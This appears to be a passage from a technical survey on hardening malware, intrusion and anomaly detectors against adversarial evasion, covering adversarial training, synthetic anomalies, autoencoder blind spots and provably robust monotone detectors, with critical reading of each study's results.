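Evasion results also depend on which malware files are counted. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) calibrates each detector's threshold to a false-alarm rate, then tests only on malware that all the detectors catch before any manipulation. This keeps malware that a detector would have missed anyway from affecting its result. But the shared set contains only the easiest malware to detect, so the detection rate on unmodified malware has to be reported too. The evasion rate in *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* divides successful evasions by all the files submitted to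 the detector, so it isn't comparable with a rate computed only on malware the detector had caught.

### Searching when features are on or off

Gradient steps don't apply directly to malware features, which often record only whether something is present. Al-Dujaili and colleagues described each program by which of 22,761 Windows functions it calls. Their attacker could add calls but not remove them. A program that calls 100 of these functions therefore has $2^{22{,}661}$ allowed versions, too many to try.

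The researchers tested four ways of searching. Two take 50 small gradient steps as if the features were continuous, then round each feature to 0 or 1, using a fixed cut-off in one and a random cut-off in the other. The other two switch features directly, either one at a time or several at once, and keep the version with the highest loss. All four keep every function the original program calls. The researchers trained one network with each search, and another with an earlier method designed only to raise the network's "benign" output. They then attacked every network with all five methods.

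| Search used in training | False-alarm rate | Distinct malware versions seen, relative to ordinary training | Evasion by the same search | Evasion by the most successful search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2% | 1.0 | – | 99.7% |
| Fixed rounding | 9.6% | 2.6 | 6.4% | 99.2% |
| Random rounding | 11.8% | 4.0 | 5.9% | 35.0% |
| Several features at once | 8.2% | 3.5 | 7.6% | 68.4% |
| One feature at a time | 9.1% | 1.0 | 7.9% | 99.5% |
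| Earlier method | 4.3% | 1.6 | 15.6% | 69.3% |

The last two columns matter most. Every network looks well protected against the search it trained on, but two of the five are almost as easy to evade as the original network when tested against the other searches. Random rounding did best and also gave the network the widest variety of malware to train on, which Al-Dujaili and colleagues take as a sign that variety is what matters.

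The comparison isn't matched, because the false-alarm rates differ. A rise of a few points in the false-alarm rate is unlikely to explain a fall in evasion from 99.7% to 35.0%, but it could explain some of the smaller differences. For example, the earlier method had by far the lowest false-alarm rate and might have been harder to evade with a lower threshold.

*Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) tested twelve attacks and four defences on malware. Every defence except adversarial training worked less well on malware than on images.

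### Training on edited programs

Many security detectors use decision trees, which have no useful gradient, or features that the defender can't turn back into a working program. The defender can still find training examples by editing the program itself and checking the detector's score. *One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025) does this for malicious Python packages. It searches for the combination of source-code changes that gives the lowest score while preserving what the package does. Training on the results made the detector 2.5 times as robust to such changes.

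They also ran the original and hardened detectors on 122,398 packages collected over 80 days from PyPI, the main public repository for Python. The hardened detector found six more malicious packages with disguised code, a gain of 10%, and two fewer without it. These numbers are small, so chance could account for some of the difference. Tests on attacks written by real attackers are rare, and in this one the benefit was much smaller than the factor of 2.5.

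Reinforcement learning offers a stronger search, because an attacking agent practises on many programs and learns which sequences of changes tend to work, rather than starting afresh on each program. Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train your Antivirus*, used such an agent to harden a model from a commercial antivirus product. The model's input is a report of what a program did in an isolated environment, such as which files it opened. The agent could add entries to the report and replace most kinds of entry, but couldn't remove any, because removal might require rewriting the malware. The researchers alternated between training the agent and retraining the model for 15 rounds.

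| Training | Attack success, up to 1,000 changes | Attack success, up to 2,000 changes | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.8% | 80.2% | 99.0% |
| Gradient-based | 72.2% | 71.8% | 99.1% |
| With the agent | 0.0% | 1.6% | 99.1% |

Gradient-based training barely helped because most of its manipulations did not correspond to anything a program could do. Dyrmishi and colleagues found the same problem with unrealistic vectors. Editing the reports directly also made training practical. One training session took about 45 hours, whereas the researchers estimate that producing and running every modified program would have taken seven years.

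The near-zero figures come from a fairly narrow test. The malware belonged to only three families, and the attacker in the test could make the same kinds of changes as the one in training. The clean accuracy of 99.1% is also a poor measure of false alarms. If about a third of the test set was benign, as in the whole collection, the false-alarm rate could be anywhere from zero to about 2.7%.

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also present a theorem that a detector is robust with probability $p$ if the best possible attacker, limited to a given set of changes, succeeds against a share $1-p$ of samples. This is close to a definition. It also concerns the best attacker, whereas reinforcement learning finds only a good one, so a measured attack success rate of zero is an optimistic estimate of the detector's robustness.

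### The REPLICANT hardening study

*REPLICANT* (August 2026) extends this approach to seven Android malware detectors, from a linear model to deep networks. In each of 15 rounds, the researchers trained a new attacking agent against the current detector, collected every evading variant the agent produced while learning, and added these variants to the detector's training data. The agents modified malware by inserting code fragments from benign apps. As the detectors improved, the agents found fewer new variants, so the researchers doubled the agents' training every five rounds.

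For comparison, they hardened the same detectors with a greedy attack, which adds whichever fragment lowers the score most. Both attackers had full access to the detector and used the same fragments. The dataset contained 224,965 apps from 2021 to 2024, about 10% of them malware, and the test malware came from the two years after each detector's training period. The results are averages over the seven detectors:

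| Attack used in training | Success of the learned attack | Success of the greedy attack | F1 in the first month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 62.4% | 35.6% | 77.3 |
| Learned | 9.9% | 16.3% | 74.8 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of alarms that are real. Training with the learned attack lowered it by 5.6 points, from 80.4 to 74.8. The size of the drop varied a lot between detectors. One linear detector fell from 78.7 to 60.8, while one of the deep networks didn't get worse. Because F1 combines missed malware with false alarms, an operator can't tell from it how many false alarms the hardening added or what the detection rate would be at a fixed false-alarm limit.

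Training with the learned attack also protected detectors against the greedy attack better than training with the greedy attack itself. The greedy attack keeps choosing the same few fragments, so a detector that trains on it sees little variety. The learned attack's agent makes many odd choices while it is learning, and each one that works becomes a training example. The advantage didn't hold for every detector. The greedy attack evaded one deep network 51.2% of the time after the network trained with the learned attack, slightly more than after it trained with the greedy attack.

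In a further test, the researchers hardened the detectors using half of the code fragments. The learned attack succeeded 8.7% of the time when limited to the same half and 91.3% of the time when it could use all the fragments. The protection depended almost entirely on the attacker having only the fragments used in training.

Malware and benign apps also change over time, which reduces detection even without an attacker. The usual remedy is to retrain on newly labelled apps, in this case 400 a month. The study measured how this interacts with hardening over three years:

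| Detector | F1, averaged over time | Success of a fixed learned attack |
|---|---|---|
| No hardening or updates | 26.7 | 99.9% |
| Monthly updates | 49.8 | 98.2% |
| Hardened once | 29.5 | 0.1% |
| Hardened once, then monthly updates | 47.9 | 19.4% |
| Hardened, with another round at each update | 49.0 | 0.6% |

Ordinary updates gradually undid the hardening because they trained the detector on new apps but not on manipulated ones. Adding a round of adversarial training to each update preserved nearly all the protection and barely lowered F1. But the attacker in this test learned its strategy at the start and never adapted. An attacker trained on the hardened detector had succeeded 9.9% of the time instead of 0.1%, so the 0.6% in the last row is probably too low for an attacker that keeps adapting.

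### Network intrusion detectors

Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, applied eight attacks to fifteen network intrusion detectors, using a dataset of 6.3 million traffic records. Alatawi generated the manipulated records against one neural network and tested whether they also fooled the other models. Adversarial training cut the average success rate from 0.56 to 0.25. (The paper's abstract gives the starting figure as 0.41, but the detailed results give 0.56.)

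The average combines very different success rates. After training, two common gradient attacks succeeded only 3% and 5% of the time, but an attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs still succeeded 44% of the time. Combining several adversarially trained models lowered the average to 0.03, and all the remaining successes came from that same attack.

These figures probably overstate the protection. The same eight attacks appeared in training and testing, and nobody aimed them at the hardened models. The hardened models also learned to label manipulated traffic as a class separate from normal traffic and ordinary attacks. Another classifier in the study identified with 97% accuracy which of the eight attacks had produced a manipulated record. So each attack leaves recognisable marks, and the models may have learned to recognise these eight instead of becoming harder to evade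 in general. The manipulated records also didn't have to correspond to traffic that anyone could send.

### How robustness gets overestimated

A weak search during training can produce a detector that defeats only that search. PGD is slow because it computes several gradients for every training example, so many researchers have tried using a single large step instead. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can fail in image classifiers. Within a few passes through the training data, accuracy under a multi-step attack can collapse to almost zero while accuracy under the single-step attack rises. Sometimes it rises above clean accuracy, which is a clear warning sign because it means the attack is making images easier to classify.

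This happens because a single step always lands at the same distance from the original, so the network learns to do well only at that distance. In one of their examples, the network withstood a change three-quarters as large as the one used in training but failed against a change only a quarter as large. Varying the step size during training prevents this. Teymourian and colleagues also compare the gradient before and after each manipulation. In one run, the two gradients began to diverge about 50 batches before robustness visibly collapsed, which would give a defender time to intervene.

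Training can also cause gradient masking, in which the loss surface becomes so jagged or flat that the attacker's gradient search fails to find evading inputs, even though they are still nearby. In the 2013 experiments on PDF files, flat scores made neural networks look harder to evade for the same reason.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found that masking can appear by chance. TRADES is a popular form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a model's outputs on original and manipulated inputs. The researchers trained image classifiers with identical settings and changed only the random starting point. They then compared a ten-step PGD attack with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four stronger attacks:

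| Training run | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 24.4% | 20.3% |
| Unstable | 28.7% | 10.4% |

A defender who used PGD to choose between these models would have picked the one that was about half as robust. An attack that uses no gradients reduced the unstable model's accuracy to 12.2%, much lower than PGD did. This is the typical sign of gradient masking, because an attack with less information shouldn't do better. By this criterion, seven out of ten runs were unstable with batches of 256 images, all ten with 128 and none with 512. A higher learning rate, a lower weight on robustness and a larger number of classes also made the problem more common, so a monitor with only two classes may be less prone to it. Trying one gradient-free attack is an easy way to check for masking.

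Testing a detector against the same attacker used to train it is probably the easiest mistake to make. Even on new malware, that attacker's manipulations resemble ones the detector has already seen. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues therefore train a new attacker from scratch against the finished detector, using held-out malware, and report the new attacker's success rate.

### What an adaptive evaluation needs

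An adequate evaluation aims its attacks at the final detector, with its threshold already set to the false-alarm limit. It should include:

- several kinds of attack, at least one of which uses no gradients;
- an attack suited to the detector's design, such as one that accounts for the split points in decision trees;
- an attacker trained from scratch against the hardened detector;
- some changes or tools that played no part in training;
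- a longer run of each attack, to see whether more effort would have succeeded;
- detection rates on unmodified attacks and at several limits on the size of the change.

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) comes close to this standard in its tests of four network intrusion detectors that had only ordinary training. Zaro set the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate on benign traffic and let the attacker alter only 42 features that a sender can influence, such as packet sizes and timing. Zaro used a random control, two gradient attacks from a substitute model, a direct gradient attack on the neural networks, and a gradient-free search. The gradient-free search tries only the two ends of each feature's allowed range, so it could miss weak spots in between. Zaro therefore added a search that tries values on either side of the trees' split points, and then an exact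 method that solves for the best evasion. The exact method confirmed that the tree-based detectors were as robust as they had seemed. With changes that at most roughly doubled a typical feature, the four detectors still caught between 90.9% and 99.7% of attacks under the strongest evasion method tried.

Zaro then removed one family of attacks at a time (such as port scans or botnet traffic) from the training data, retrained the detectors, reset the thresholds and tested on the removed family.

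| Detector | Average detection of missing families |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 76.2% |
| XGBoost (another tree-based method) | 40.2% |
| Convolutional network | 25.8% |
| Transformer | 22.8% |

A detector that is very hard to fool with altered versions of known attacks can still miss most examples of an unfamiliar attack. An altered port scan stays close to the original in feature space, but a different kind of attack may be far from it.

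### How far the protection extends

Adversarial training protects against the manipulations that the inner search can generate, so training on more varied manipulations should protect better against other attacks. The evidence mostly supports this, but "more varied" can mean covering either attackers who search more cleverly among the changes the defender planned for or attackers who can make changes the defender left out.

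Broad adversarial training works fairly well against a new attack search. It worked for the PDF detectors that Tong and colleagues trained on feature changes, for the REPLICANT-trained detectors against the greedy attack, and for the network trained with random rounding.

Training has done much less against new changes. When the attacker in *REPLICANT* had all the code fragments, more varied training on the old ones lowered the learned attack's success rate to only 91.3%, compared with 96.1% after training with the greedy attack.

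Counting the manipulated versions is also a crude measure of variety. In the 2018 experiments, switching several features at once showed the network 3.5 times as many malware versions as ordinary training, and random rounding showed it 4.0 times as many, yet the worst evasion rate was nearly twice as high with switching as with rounding. Al-Dujaili and colleagues acknowledge that their count ignores where the versions lie relative to benign programs. A detector learns more from a few variants that look almost benign than from a thousand that differ in irrelevant ways, but training on those few is also most likely to cause false alarms.

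For a defender, the list of allowed changes is therefore at least as important as the training method. When a new attack tool appears, the defender needs to add its changes to the list, retrain the detector, and reset the threshold again.

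## Training anomaly detectors without attack examples

An anomaly detector learns only from normal data, so adversarial training has no attacks to modify. The defender could apply it to normal events alone, training the detector to give low scores to slightly altered versions of them. That makes it harder for an attacker to provoke false alarms, but it also enlarges the low-scoring region, where an attack must fall to evade detection.

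In *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection*, Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues (2025) adversarially trained a factory-defect detector without anomalies of any kind. Its AUC was 0.58 on unmodified images and 0.11 on manipulated ones. An AUC of 0.11 means that manipulated images of defective products usually received lower anomaly scores than manipulated images of sound ones.

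### Why an autoencoder can miss an obvious anomaly

An autoencoder may also miss an anomaly that it reconstructs perfectly, because its score is the reconstruction error. Suppose two sensors normally agree and read between 0 and 1. A linear autoencoder can compress each pair of readings to their average and output that average twice. The pair (0.6, 0.4) comes back as (0.5, 0.5), a mean squared error of 0.01. The pair (50, 50) comes back exactly, so it scores zero, although no normal reading was close to it.

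Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that every fully trained linear autoencoder reconstructs some points without error arbitrarily far from the normal data. Nonlinear networks often do the same. Most use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Far from the training data, no more units switch on or off, so the network becomes linear there. Sigmoid units, whose output levels off, are less prone to this problem far from the data but can leave a low-error region between two clusters of normal data.

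They also trained an autoencoder on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s and searched for images that it reconstructed too well. One image that looked like none of the three digits had a reconstruction error of 0.014, while the lowest error on any normal image was 8.47. Such failures appeared with only some random starting points and could vanish from one pass through the training data to the next. Normal data are enough to set a threshold that meets a false-alarm limit, which is the basis of conformal novelty detection, but an operator can't use them to find these failures or to tell which attacks the detector will miss.

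Shrinking the narrow middle layer, the obvious fix, can make the detector worse. Suppose a plant runs either pump A or pump B, never both. A linear autoencoder that reconstructs both modes must also reconstruct every mixture of them, including both pumps at full speed. Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, call this join blindness. If the middle layer is too small, the network may keep only what the two modes have in common and reconstruct normal operation badly, which causes false alarms. A nonlinear network can in principle learn the two modes without their mixtures, but ordinary training does not penalize it for reconstructing the mixtures, because the loss counts only errors on normal data.

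### Making synthetic anomalies

The missing signal can come from synthetic anomalies, which the defender makes by distorting normal events. Let $s$ be a normal event, $\tilde{s}$ a distorted version of it, and $\hat{s}$ the network's reconstruction of $\tilde{s}$. Yamaç and colleagues add this loss to the usual reconstruction error:

$$d(\hat{s}, s) + \max\left(0,\; \alpha\, d(\tilde{s}, s) - d(\hat{s}, \tilde{s})\right)$$

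Here $d$ is a distance and $\alpha$ sets a margin. The first term pulls the reconstruction towards the original event, and the second pushes it away from the distorted one. The distorted event's anomaly score is $d(\hat{s}, \tilde{s})$, so the second term trains the model to make that score at least $\alpha$ times the size of the distortion. With $\alpha = 1$, a reading that moves by 0.3 should score at least 0.3.

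Researchers trained a network on sharp photographs that they distorted with blur, sensor noise, resampling and compression, then tested whether it could pick out degraded images. The average AUC over 16 tests rose from 0.504 to 0.929. It rose from 0.440 to 0.946 on rain and from 0.295 to 0.967 on underwater effects, neither of which appeared in training. A much larger variational autoencoder, which adds randomness to its middle layer, reconstructed blurred images better than sharp ones and had an AUC of 0.133 on blur.

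That is good transfer to new kinds of degradation such as rain, but an attacker would search for the detector's weak points. The method's guarantee covers only distortions like those sampled in training, and Yamaç and colleagues did not test it against an attacker.

Opinions differ on how realistic synthetic anomalies have to be. *Multi-Modal Anomaly Detection* (2026), a survey, treats them as points just outside the normal data that serve to tighten the detector's boundary and don't need to match real anomalies. *TPA-AD* (2026), which detects faults in bearings, also aims to place them roughly in the direction of possible real faults. That condition is sensible, but meeting it requires some knowledge of the faults or attacks, which the defender is assumed not to have.

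### COBRA

Mirzaei and colleagues combine synthetic anomalies with adversarial training in a method called COBRA, for images. It prepares and uses them as follows:

1. Apply at least two severe distortions to a normal image, such as rotation, heavy blur, or cutting out a patch and pasting it elsewhere.
2. Check that the result is no longer normal. A separate network describes each image by a list of numbers, and a statistical model of the normal images measures how unusual that list is. If the image is not among the most unusual 5%, distort it again.
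3. Search for small pixel changes, to both the normal and the distorted images, that raise the training loss most.
4. Train on the manipulated images together with the originals.

The check in step 2 matters more here than in ordinary training. *FrameShield* (2025), a paper on video, explains that adversarial training amplifies wrong labels. If a normal image is labeled "anomaly", the search makes it look even more normal, and the detector then learns to raise an alarm on it.

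COBRA's loss adapts contrastive learning, which trains a network $f$ to place similar images close together. Each image $x$ yields two lightly altered copies, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which form a positive pair. Standard contrastive learning pulls positive pairs together and pushes all other pairs apart. If both images in one of these other pairs are normal, or both are distorted, Mirzaei and colleagues call it a spurious negative pair, because pushing the two apart doesn't help distinguish normal images from anomalies. A batch of 64 normal and 64 distorted images contains 8,128 pairs, of which 4,032 are spurious.

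Their remedy gives extra weight to the one pair that certainly belongs apart, an image and its own distorted version $\Upsilon(x)$. Write $q(a,b) = \exp(\mathrm{sim}(f(a), f(b))/t)$, where $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity and $t$ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss responds to it. For a copy $x_i$ and one of its positive partners $x_j$, the loss is

$$\ell_{ij} = \log Z_i - \log\left[\,q(x_i, x_j) - q(x_i, \Upsilon(x))\,\right]$$

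The total $Z_i$ sums $q(x_i, x_k)$ over every positive partner of $x_i$, including its manipulated version, and over the copies of all other images in the batch. COBRA sums $\ell_{ij}$ over both copies of the image and all their partners. Suppose $t = 0.5$, and a copy has similarity 0.9 to its partner and 0.1 to the distorted image. The bracket is then $e^{1.8} - e^{0.2} \approx 4.8$. If a manipulation raises the second similarity to 0.6, the bracket falls to 2.7 and the loss rises. The spurious pairs remain in $Z_i$, so the loss outweighs them but doesn't remove them. As printed, the formula is also undefined when an image is closer to its distorted version than to its copy, because the bracket is negative and has no logarithm. The full method adds an ordinary classification loss that separates normal from distorted images.

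The main test allowed changes of at most 4/255 of the brightness range per pixel, or 2/255 for high-resolution images. The attack took 1,000 gradient steps from each of ten random starts. It raised the scores of normal images and lowered those of anomalies.

| Detector | Ten datasets, clean AUC | Ten datasets, attacked AUC | Factory defects, clean AUC | Factory defects, attacked AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
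| Transformaly (ordinary training) | 0.881 | 0.041 | 0.885 | 0.022 |
| ZARND (earlier robust method) | 0.804 | 0.397 | 0.716 | 0.301 |
| COBRA | 0.841 | 0.658 | 0.891 | 0.751 |

This is a large improvement, but adversarial training somewhat lowers performance on unmodified images, where the same method reached 0.907 without it. The synthetic anomalies seem to contribute more than the new loss. On four of the datasets, leaving them out lowered the average AUC under attack from 0.710 to 0.413, while replacing the loss with standard contrastive learning lowered it to 0.608. Synthetic anomalies don't work with every method, though. *PatchGuard* (2025) reports that several existing detectors trained on them remained weak even after adversarial training.

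Some of COBRA's results under attack are implausibly high. On pictures of carpet, the AUC was 0.607 without an attack and 0.849 with one. A worst-case attack can't raise the AUC, so either the search for one failed or the figure is a misprint. Counting carpet at 0.607 would lower the factory average only from 0.751 to about 0.735, and the strongest of the other attacks lowered it to 0.748, so the overall result still holds. An operator would still need the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm limit, which an AUC doesn't give.

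### Power demand that a forecast learns to follow

Detectors that forecast the next reading can fail much as autoencoders do. *Mitigating Over-Generalization in Anomalous Power Consumption Detection using Adversarial Training* (Madabhushi and Dewri, 2025) studies attackers who hijack water heaters, thermostats and car chargers to create surges in electricity demand. The detector predicts a household's power use from the previous 60 readings and scores the prediction error. When an attack adds 12 kW for three hours, a simple neural network soon predicts the extra 12 kW too, so the error shrinks and the alarm stops. Attack readings also distort later forecasts, which causes false alarms on normal readings.

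They retrained the networks with 5% of the examples altered. Each altered example had a change of 4 to 13 kW in its most recent reading only, and the network still had to predict the true next value. The table gives results for sudden surges and for gradual ones that build up step by step:

| Network | Extra training | Sudden: detection / false alarms | Gradual: detection / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
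| Simple | None | 55% / 48% | 52% / 49% |
| Simple | One-step gradient | 99% / 5% | 80% / 6% |
| LSTM (has a memory) | None | 51% / 44% | 52% / 46% |
| LSTM | One-step gradient | 95% / 12% | 86% / 15% |
| LSTM | Multi-step gradient | 45% / 19% | 44% / 20% |
| CNN-LSTM | None | 96% / 6% | 80% / 8% |
| CNN-LSTM | One-step gradient | 96% / 5% | 81% / 8% |

The simple network improved greatly, while the most complex one had little room to improve. But the method is adversarial training mostly in name, because Madabhushi and Dewri reversed the usual gradient step, so it searches for changes that reduce the prediction error instead of increasing it. Random changes of the same size worked nearly as well for the simple network. The benefit probably came from training the network to ignore sudden jumps rather than from finding worst cases.

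A household that is not under attack could see far more false alarms than the 5% reported for the simple network. The network's threshold was the 80th percentile of scores on validation data, which flags about a fifth of ordinary readings. The 5% comes from tests that all contained attacks. The score divides each error by the average of all past errors, so large errors during an attack lower the scores of the normal readings that follow.

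Although the simulated attackers knew nothing about the detector, gradual surges still got past it more often because each step looks like ordinary variation. Madabhushi and Dewri suggest checking the total increase over a period, much as CUSUM accumulates residuals.

### Outlier exposure and more regular normal data

Outlier exposure adds known outliers to the training data instead of generating synthetic ones. It assumes that the defender has known outliers to use and that future attacks will resemble them. Mirzaei and colleagues object that outside collections of outliers take a lot of work to clean, because any normal samples left in them mislead the detector, and that these collections can bias the detector towards the outliers used in training.

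Another approach is to narrow what counts as normal. *Learning from the Good Ones* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a system that forecasts blood glucose and recommends insulin doses. The attacker falsifies glucose readings so that the system recommends too much insulin, and an anomaly detector checks the readings before the system uses them. A detector trained on all 12 patients in the dataset missed many false readings for a patient whose real glucose was often high, because falsely high readings looked ordinary for that person.

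They therefore simulated an attack on every patient and scored its effect at each moment. The score was the squared change in the glucose forecast, multiplied by a severity weight that ranged from 2 to 64 and was highest when the attack made dangerously low glucose look high. They then grouped patients with similar score histories and trained only on the group that the attack affected least, which contained three of the 12 patients.

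For a nearest-neighbour detector, which scores a reading by its distance from the closest training data, the detection rate rose by 27.5% and precision (the share of alarms that are real) fell by 5%. For a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the normal data, the detection rate rose by 16.8% and precision by 7.5%. These are relative changes. A third detector, the neural network MAD-GAN, detected every attack either way.

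The follow-up, *ROAST* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2026), adds outlier exposure by training detectors on normal data from the less affected patients and manipulated versions of that data. It covers two hospital datasets as well as the glucose data, where it selects the same three patients. Averaged over the three datasets and three detectors, the detection rate rose by 16.2% against a black-box attack and by 3.93% against a white-box gradient attack. Much of the black-box average comes from an 89.8% gain for the support vector machine on hospital mortality data. The other eight combinations of dataset and detector gained about 7% on average.

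Precision fell in only one of the nine black-box tests, by 4.97% for the nearest-neighbour detector on glucose data. Under the gradient attack, however, that detector's precision fell from 0.60 to 0.39, which raised the number of false alarms per real one from about 0.7 to 1.5. A narrower definition of normal has this effect because the excluded patients' healthy readings may now look abnormal.

The comparison also doesn't hold false alarms equal. The nearest-neighbour threshold was set at the median training score, so the version trained only on normal data flagged half of that data as anomalous, which is too many false alarms for clinical use. The gains could be larger or smaller with the threshold set at a realistic false-alarm limit.

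Selecting patients seemed to help beyond outlier exposure alone, since detectors trained on all patients with the same kind of exposure detected fewer black-box attacks. Against a multi-step gradient attack, though, ROAST detected 62% and the all-patient version 65%. The excluded patients' average detection rate rose from 0.65 to 0.71 across five detectors and four attacks. None of the attackers knew about the anomaly detector, and Elnawawy and colleagues acknowledge that one who did might evade it more often.

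### Training on the attacker's noise

A defender who can run the attack can train directly on manipulated attack data. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems*, using data from a water treatment testbed and a water distribution testbed. They left the anomaly detector unchanged and trained two extra classifiers, a neural network and a random forest, to separate original data from data with adversarial noise.

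On the treatment plant, both classifiers scored an F1 of 0.99 when trained and tested with 10% noise on the sensors. When the test noise was only 1%, F1 fell to 0.00, meaning that they caught essentially no attacks. Training on 1% noise worked at both test noise levels. Jia and colleagues conclude that such attacks are generally hard to detect unless the noise is large. Their results also fit a more specific rule, that the classifiers succeeded whenever the test noise affected the same kinds of signal as the training noise and was at least as large. Otherwise, the results ranged from perfect to useless.

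That suggests training on the smallest manipulations worth catching, but these are also the closest to normal operation. Half of the test data was manipulated, so a classifier with 99% accuracy could still have a false-alarm rate of 2%, or one false alarm every 50 seconds at one reading per second. The attacker also never tried to evade the new classifiers.

### Does the robustness carry over to real attacks?

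Robustness learned from synthetic anomalies carries over to real ones to some extent, and it carries over better when the two are more alike. COBRA shows this by replacing its own method of making anomalies with others. On factory defects, cutting and pasting patches gave an AUC of 0.708 under attack, while a large image generator gave 0.364. On ImageNet, where an anomaly is a picture of a different kind of object, patches gave 0.434 and the generator gave 0.641. A pasted patch looks something like a scratch or a missing part, but it doesn't turn one object into another. A defender who picks the right distortion has therefore used knowledge about the real anomalies, even if the training data contains no examples of them.

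COBRA's factory test is the best evidence of transfer here, because it starts from real defects that the detector never trained on. But the attacker could make only small pixel changes, the same kind as in training. Evidence about a security monitor would have to start from recorded attacks that weren't used in any decision about the detector. This is stricter than common practice. For their standard benchmarks, Yamaç and colleagues used a validation set containing anomalies to choose which version of each network to keep. An operator with only normal data can't do that.

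A convincing test would start from those recorded attacks, apply the same adaptive evaluation that supervised detectors need, and reject any manipulation that made an attack harmless. It would also include a detector trained on random distortions, since the power-grid study suggests that these may be enough. For a plant, it would report the largest undetected damage, as the earlier work on stealthy attacks did.

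Recorded attacks are scarce, and testing on them can't reveal blind spots that no past attacker has used. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for those blind spots by using gradient steps to find inputs that look nothing like normal data but have a low reconstruction error. Attackers couldn't produce some of these inputs, so someone who knows the system has to check them. The search needs no attack examples, so an operator can run it before putting the detector into service.

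## Detectors with provable robustness

A search for blind spots finds only the ones it happens to reach, so a monitor that survives every known attack may still fail against the next one. A certificate is a proof that no change in a stated set alters the monitor's decision. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, define it for a classifier $f$ and an input $x$ as

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \in \mathcal{N}(x)$$

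where $\mathcal{N}(x)$ contains every allowed version of $x$. No test could try them all. More than $10^{606}$ files lie within 128 single-byte edits of a 10-kilobyte program, and a certificate for that distance covers every one of them, including those that only a future attack would find. It promises nothing about 129 edits.

A monitor usually needs to meet only half of this condition. An attack that raises an alarm must still raise one after any allowed change. This guarantee doesn't cover an attack the monitor missed before anyone altered it. Like any measure of robustness, a certificate means little unless the false-alarm rate is reported with it.

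### Scores that can only rise

If an attacker can only add things to a program, and additions can never lower the score, then no amount of adding evades the monitor. Gimenez and colleagues prove this in two steps. Let $\varphi(P)$ be the features of a program $P$, and let $P'$ be an edited version. If no available edit can lower any feature, then $\varphi(P) \le \varphi(P')$. If the detector is also monotone, meaning that its score $f$ never falls when a feature rises, then

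$$f(\varphi(P')) \ge f(\varphi(P)) \ge \tau$$

so the alarm stays on. The proof puts no limit on the number or size of the edits.

Gimenez and colleagues ran eight attacks, each for up to a minute, on 200 malicious Windows programs that the detector under test had caught. The detectors used either a standard set of several thousand features or 40 features that the researchers had picked because an attacker without the source code would struggle to reduce them.

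| Detector | Features | AUC | Programs that resisted all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | Standard | 0.975 | 75.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | Standard | 0.927 | 73.5% |
| Monotone boosted trees | Hand-picked | 0.762 | 100% |
| Neural network | Hand-picked | 0.899 | 100% |
| ERDALT | Standard | 0.930 | 96.0% |

Making the trees monotone on the standard features reduced performance without adding robustness, because many of those features can decrease. On the hand-picked features, none of the eight attacks evaded the monotone trees or the ordinary neural network. Only the trees are provably robust, so another attack might still evade the network. Provable robustness lowered AUC by 0.137 here, but that figure doesn't show how much detection would be lost at a strict false-alarm limit.

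ERDALT, the framework in the last row, tries to learn suitable features instead of relying on an expert to pick them. Swapping a call to one Windows function for an equivalent, for example, changes the two counts by $\delta = (-1, +1)$, which breaks the monotone argument. The sum of the two counts doesn't change, however, so a detector can safely use that. ERDALT starts with a linear layer $L$, trained so that $L(\delta) \ge 0$ for every known edit, and puts a monotone network on top. If an attacker makes $n$ edits, then

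$$L(\varphi(P')) - L(\varphi(P)) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\delta_i) \ge 0$$

and the score can't fall. This is a proof only if the defender knows every possible $\delta$ and each edit has the same effect on every program. In the experiments, ERDALT learned from 1,033 manipulated programs, so it has no certificate, and attacks got 4% of the test programs past it. Adding adversarial training stopped all the attacks but lowered the AUC to 0.855.

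Gimenez and colleagues also prove a converse, that any robust detector is equivalent to a monotone one on the right features. The robust detector's own decision can serve as the only feature, with 1 for an alarm and 0 for none. Allowed edits can't turn a 1 into a 0, so they can only raise this feature. Requiring monotonicity therefore doesn't rule out any robust detector. But the theorem doesn't help much in finding one, because this construction needs a robust detector to start from.

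### A cheaper monotone detector

A monotone detector has to ignore evidence that a program is benign, because an attacker could add that evidence. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) reduces this drawback with MalSets, an Android malware detector that treats an app as a set of text strings, such as the permissions it requests and the functions it calls. A language model turns each string into numbers, and a small network turns those into 200 values, called channels. For each channel, MalSets keeps only the largest value across the app's strings. The final score is a weighted sum of these maximums, with no negative weights.

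The proof takes one line. If $S$ is the app's set of strings, $o$ is whatever the attacker adds, and $r$ gives the channel values, then

$$r(S \cup o) = \max(r(S), r(o)) \ge r(S)$$

in every channel, so the score can't fall. An ordinary network adds up the contributions of the features instead. If a malicious feature contributes 5 to a sum, an attacker can cancel it with fifty harmless features that contribute −0.1 each. Under the maximum, the 5 stays.

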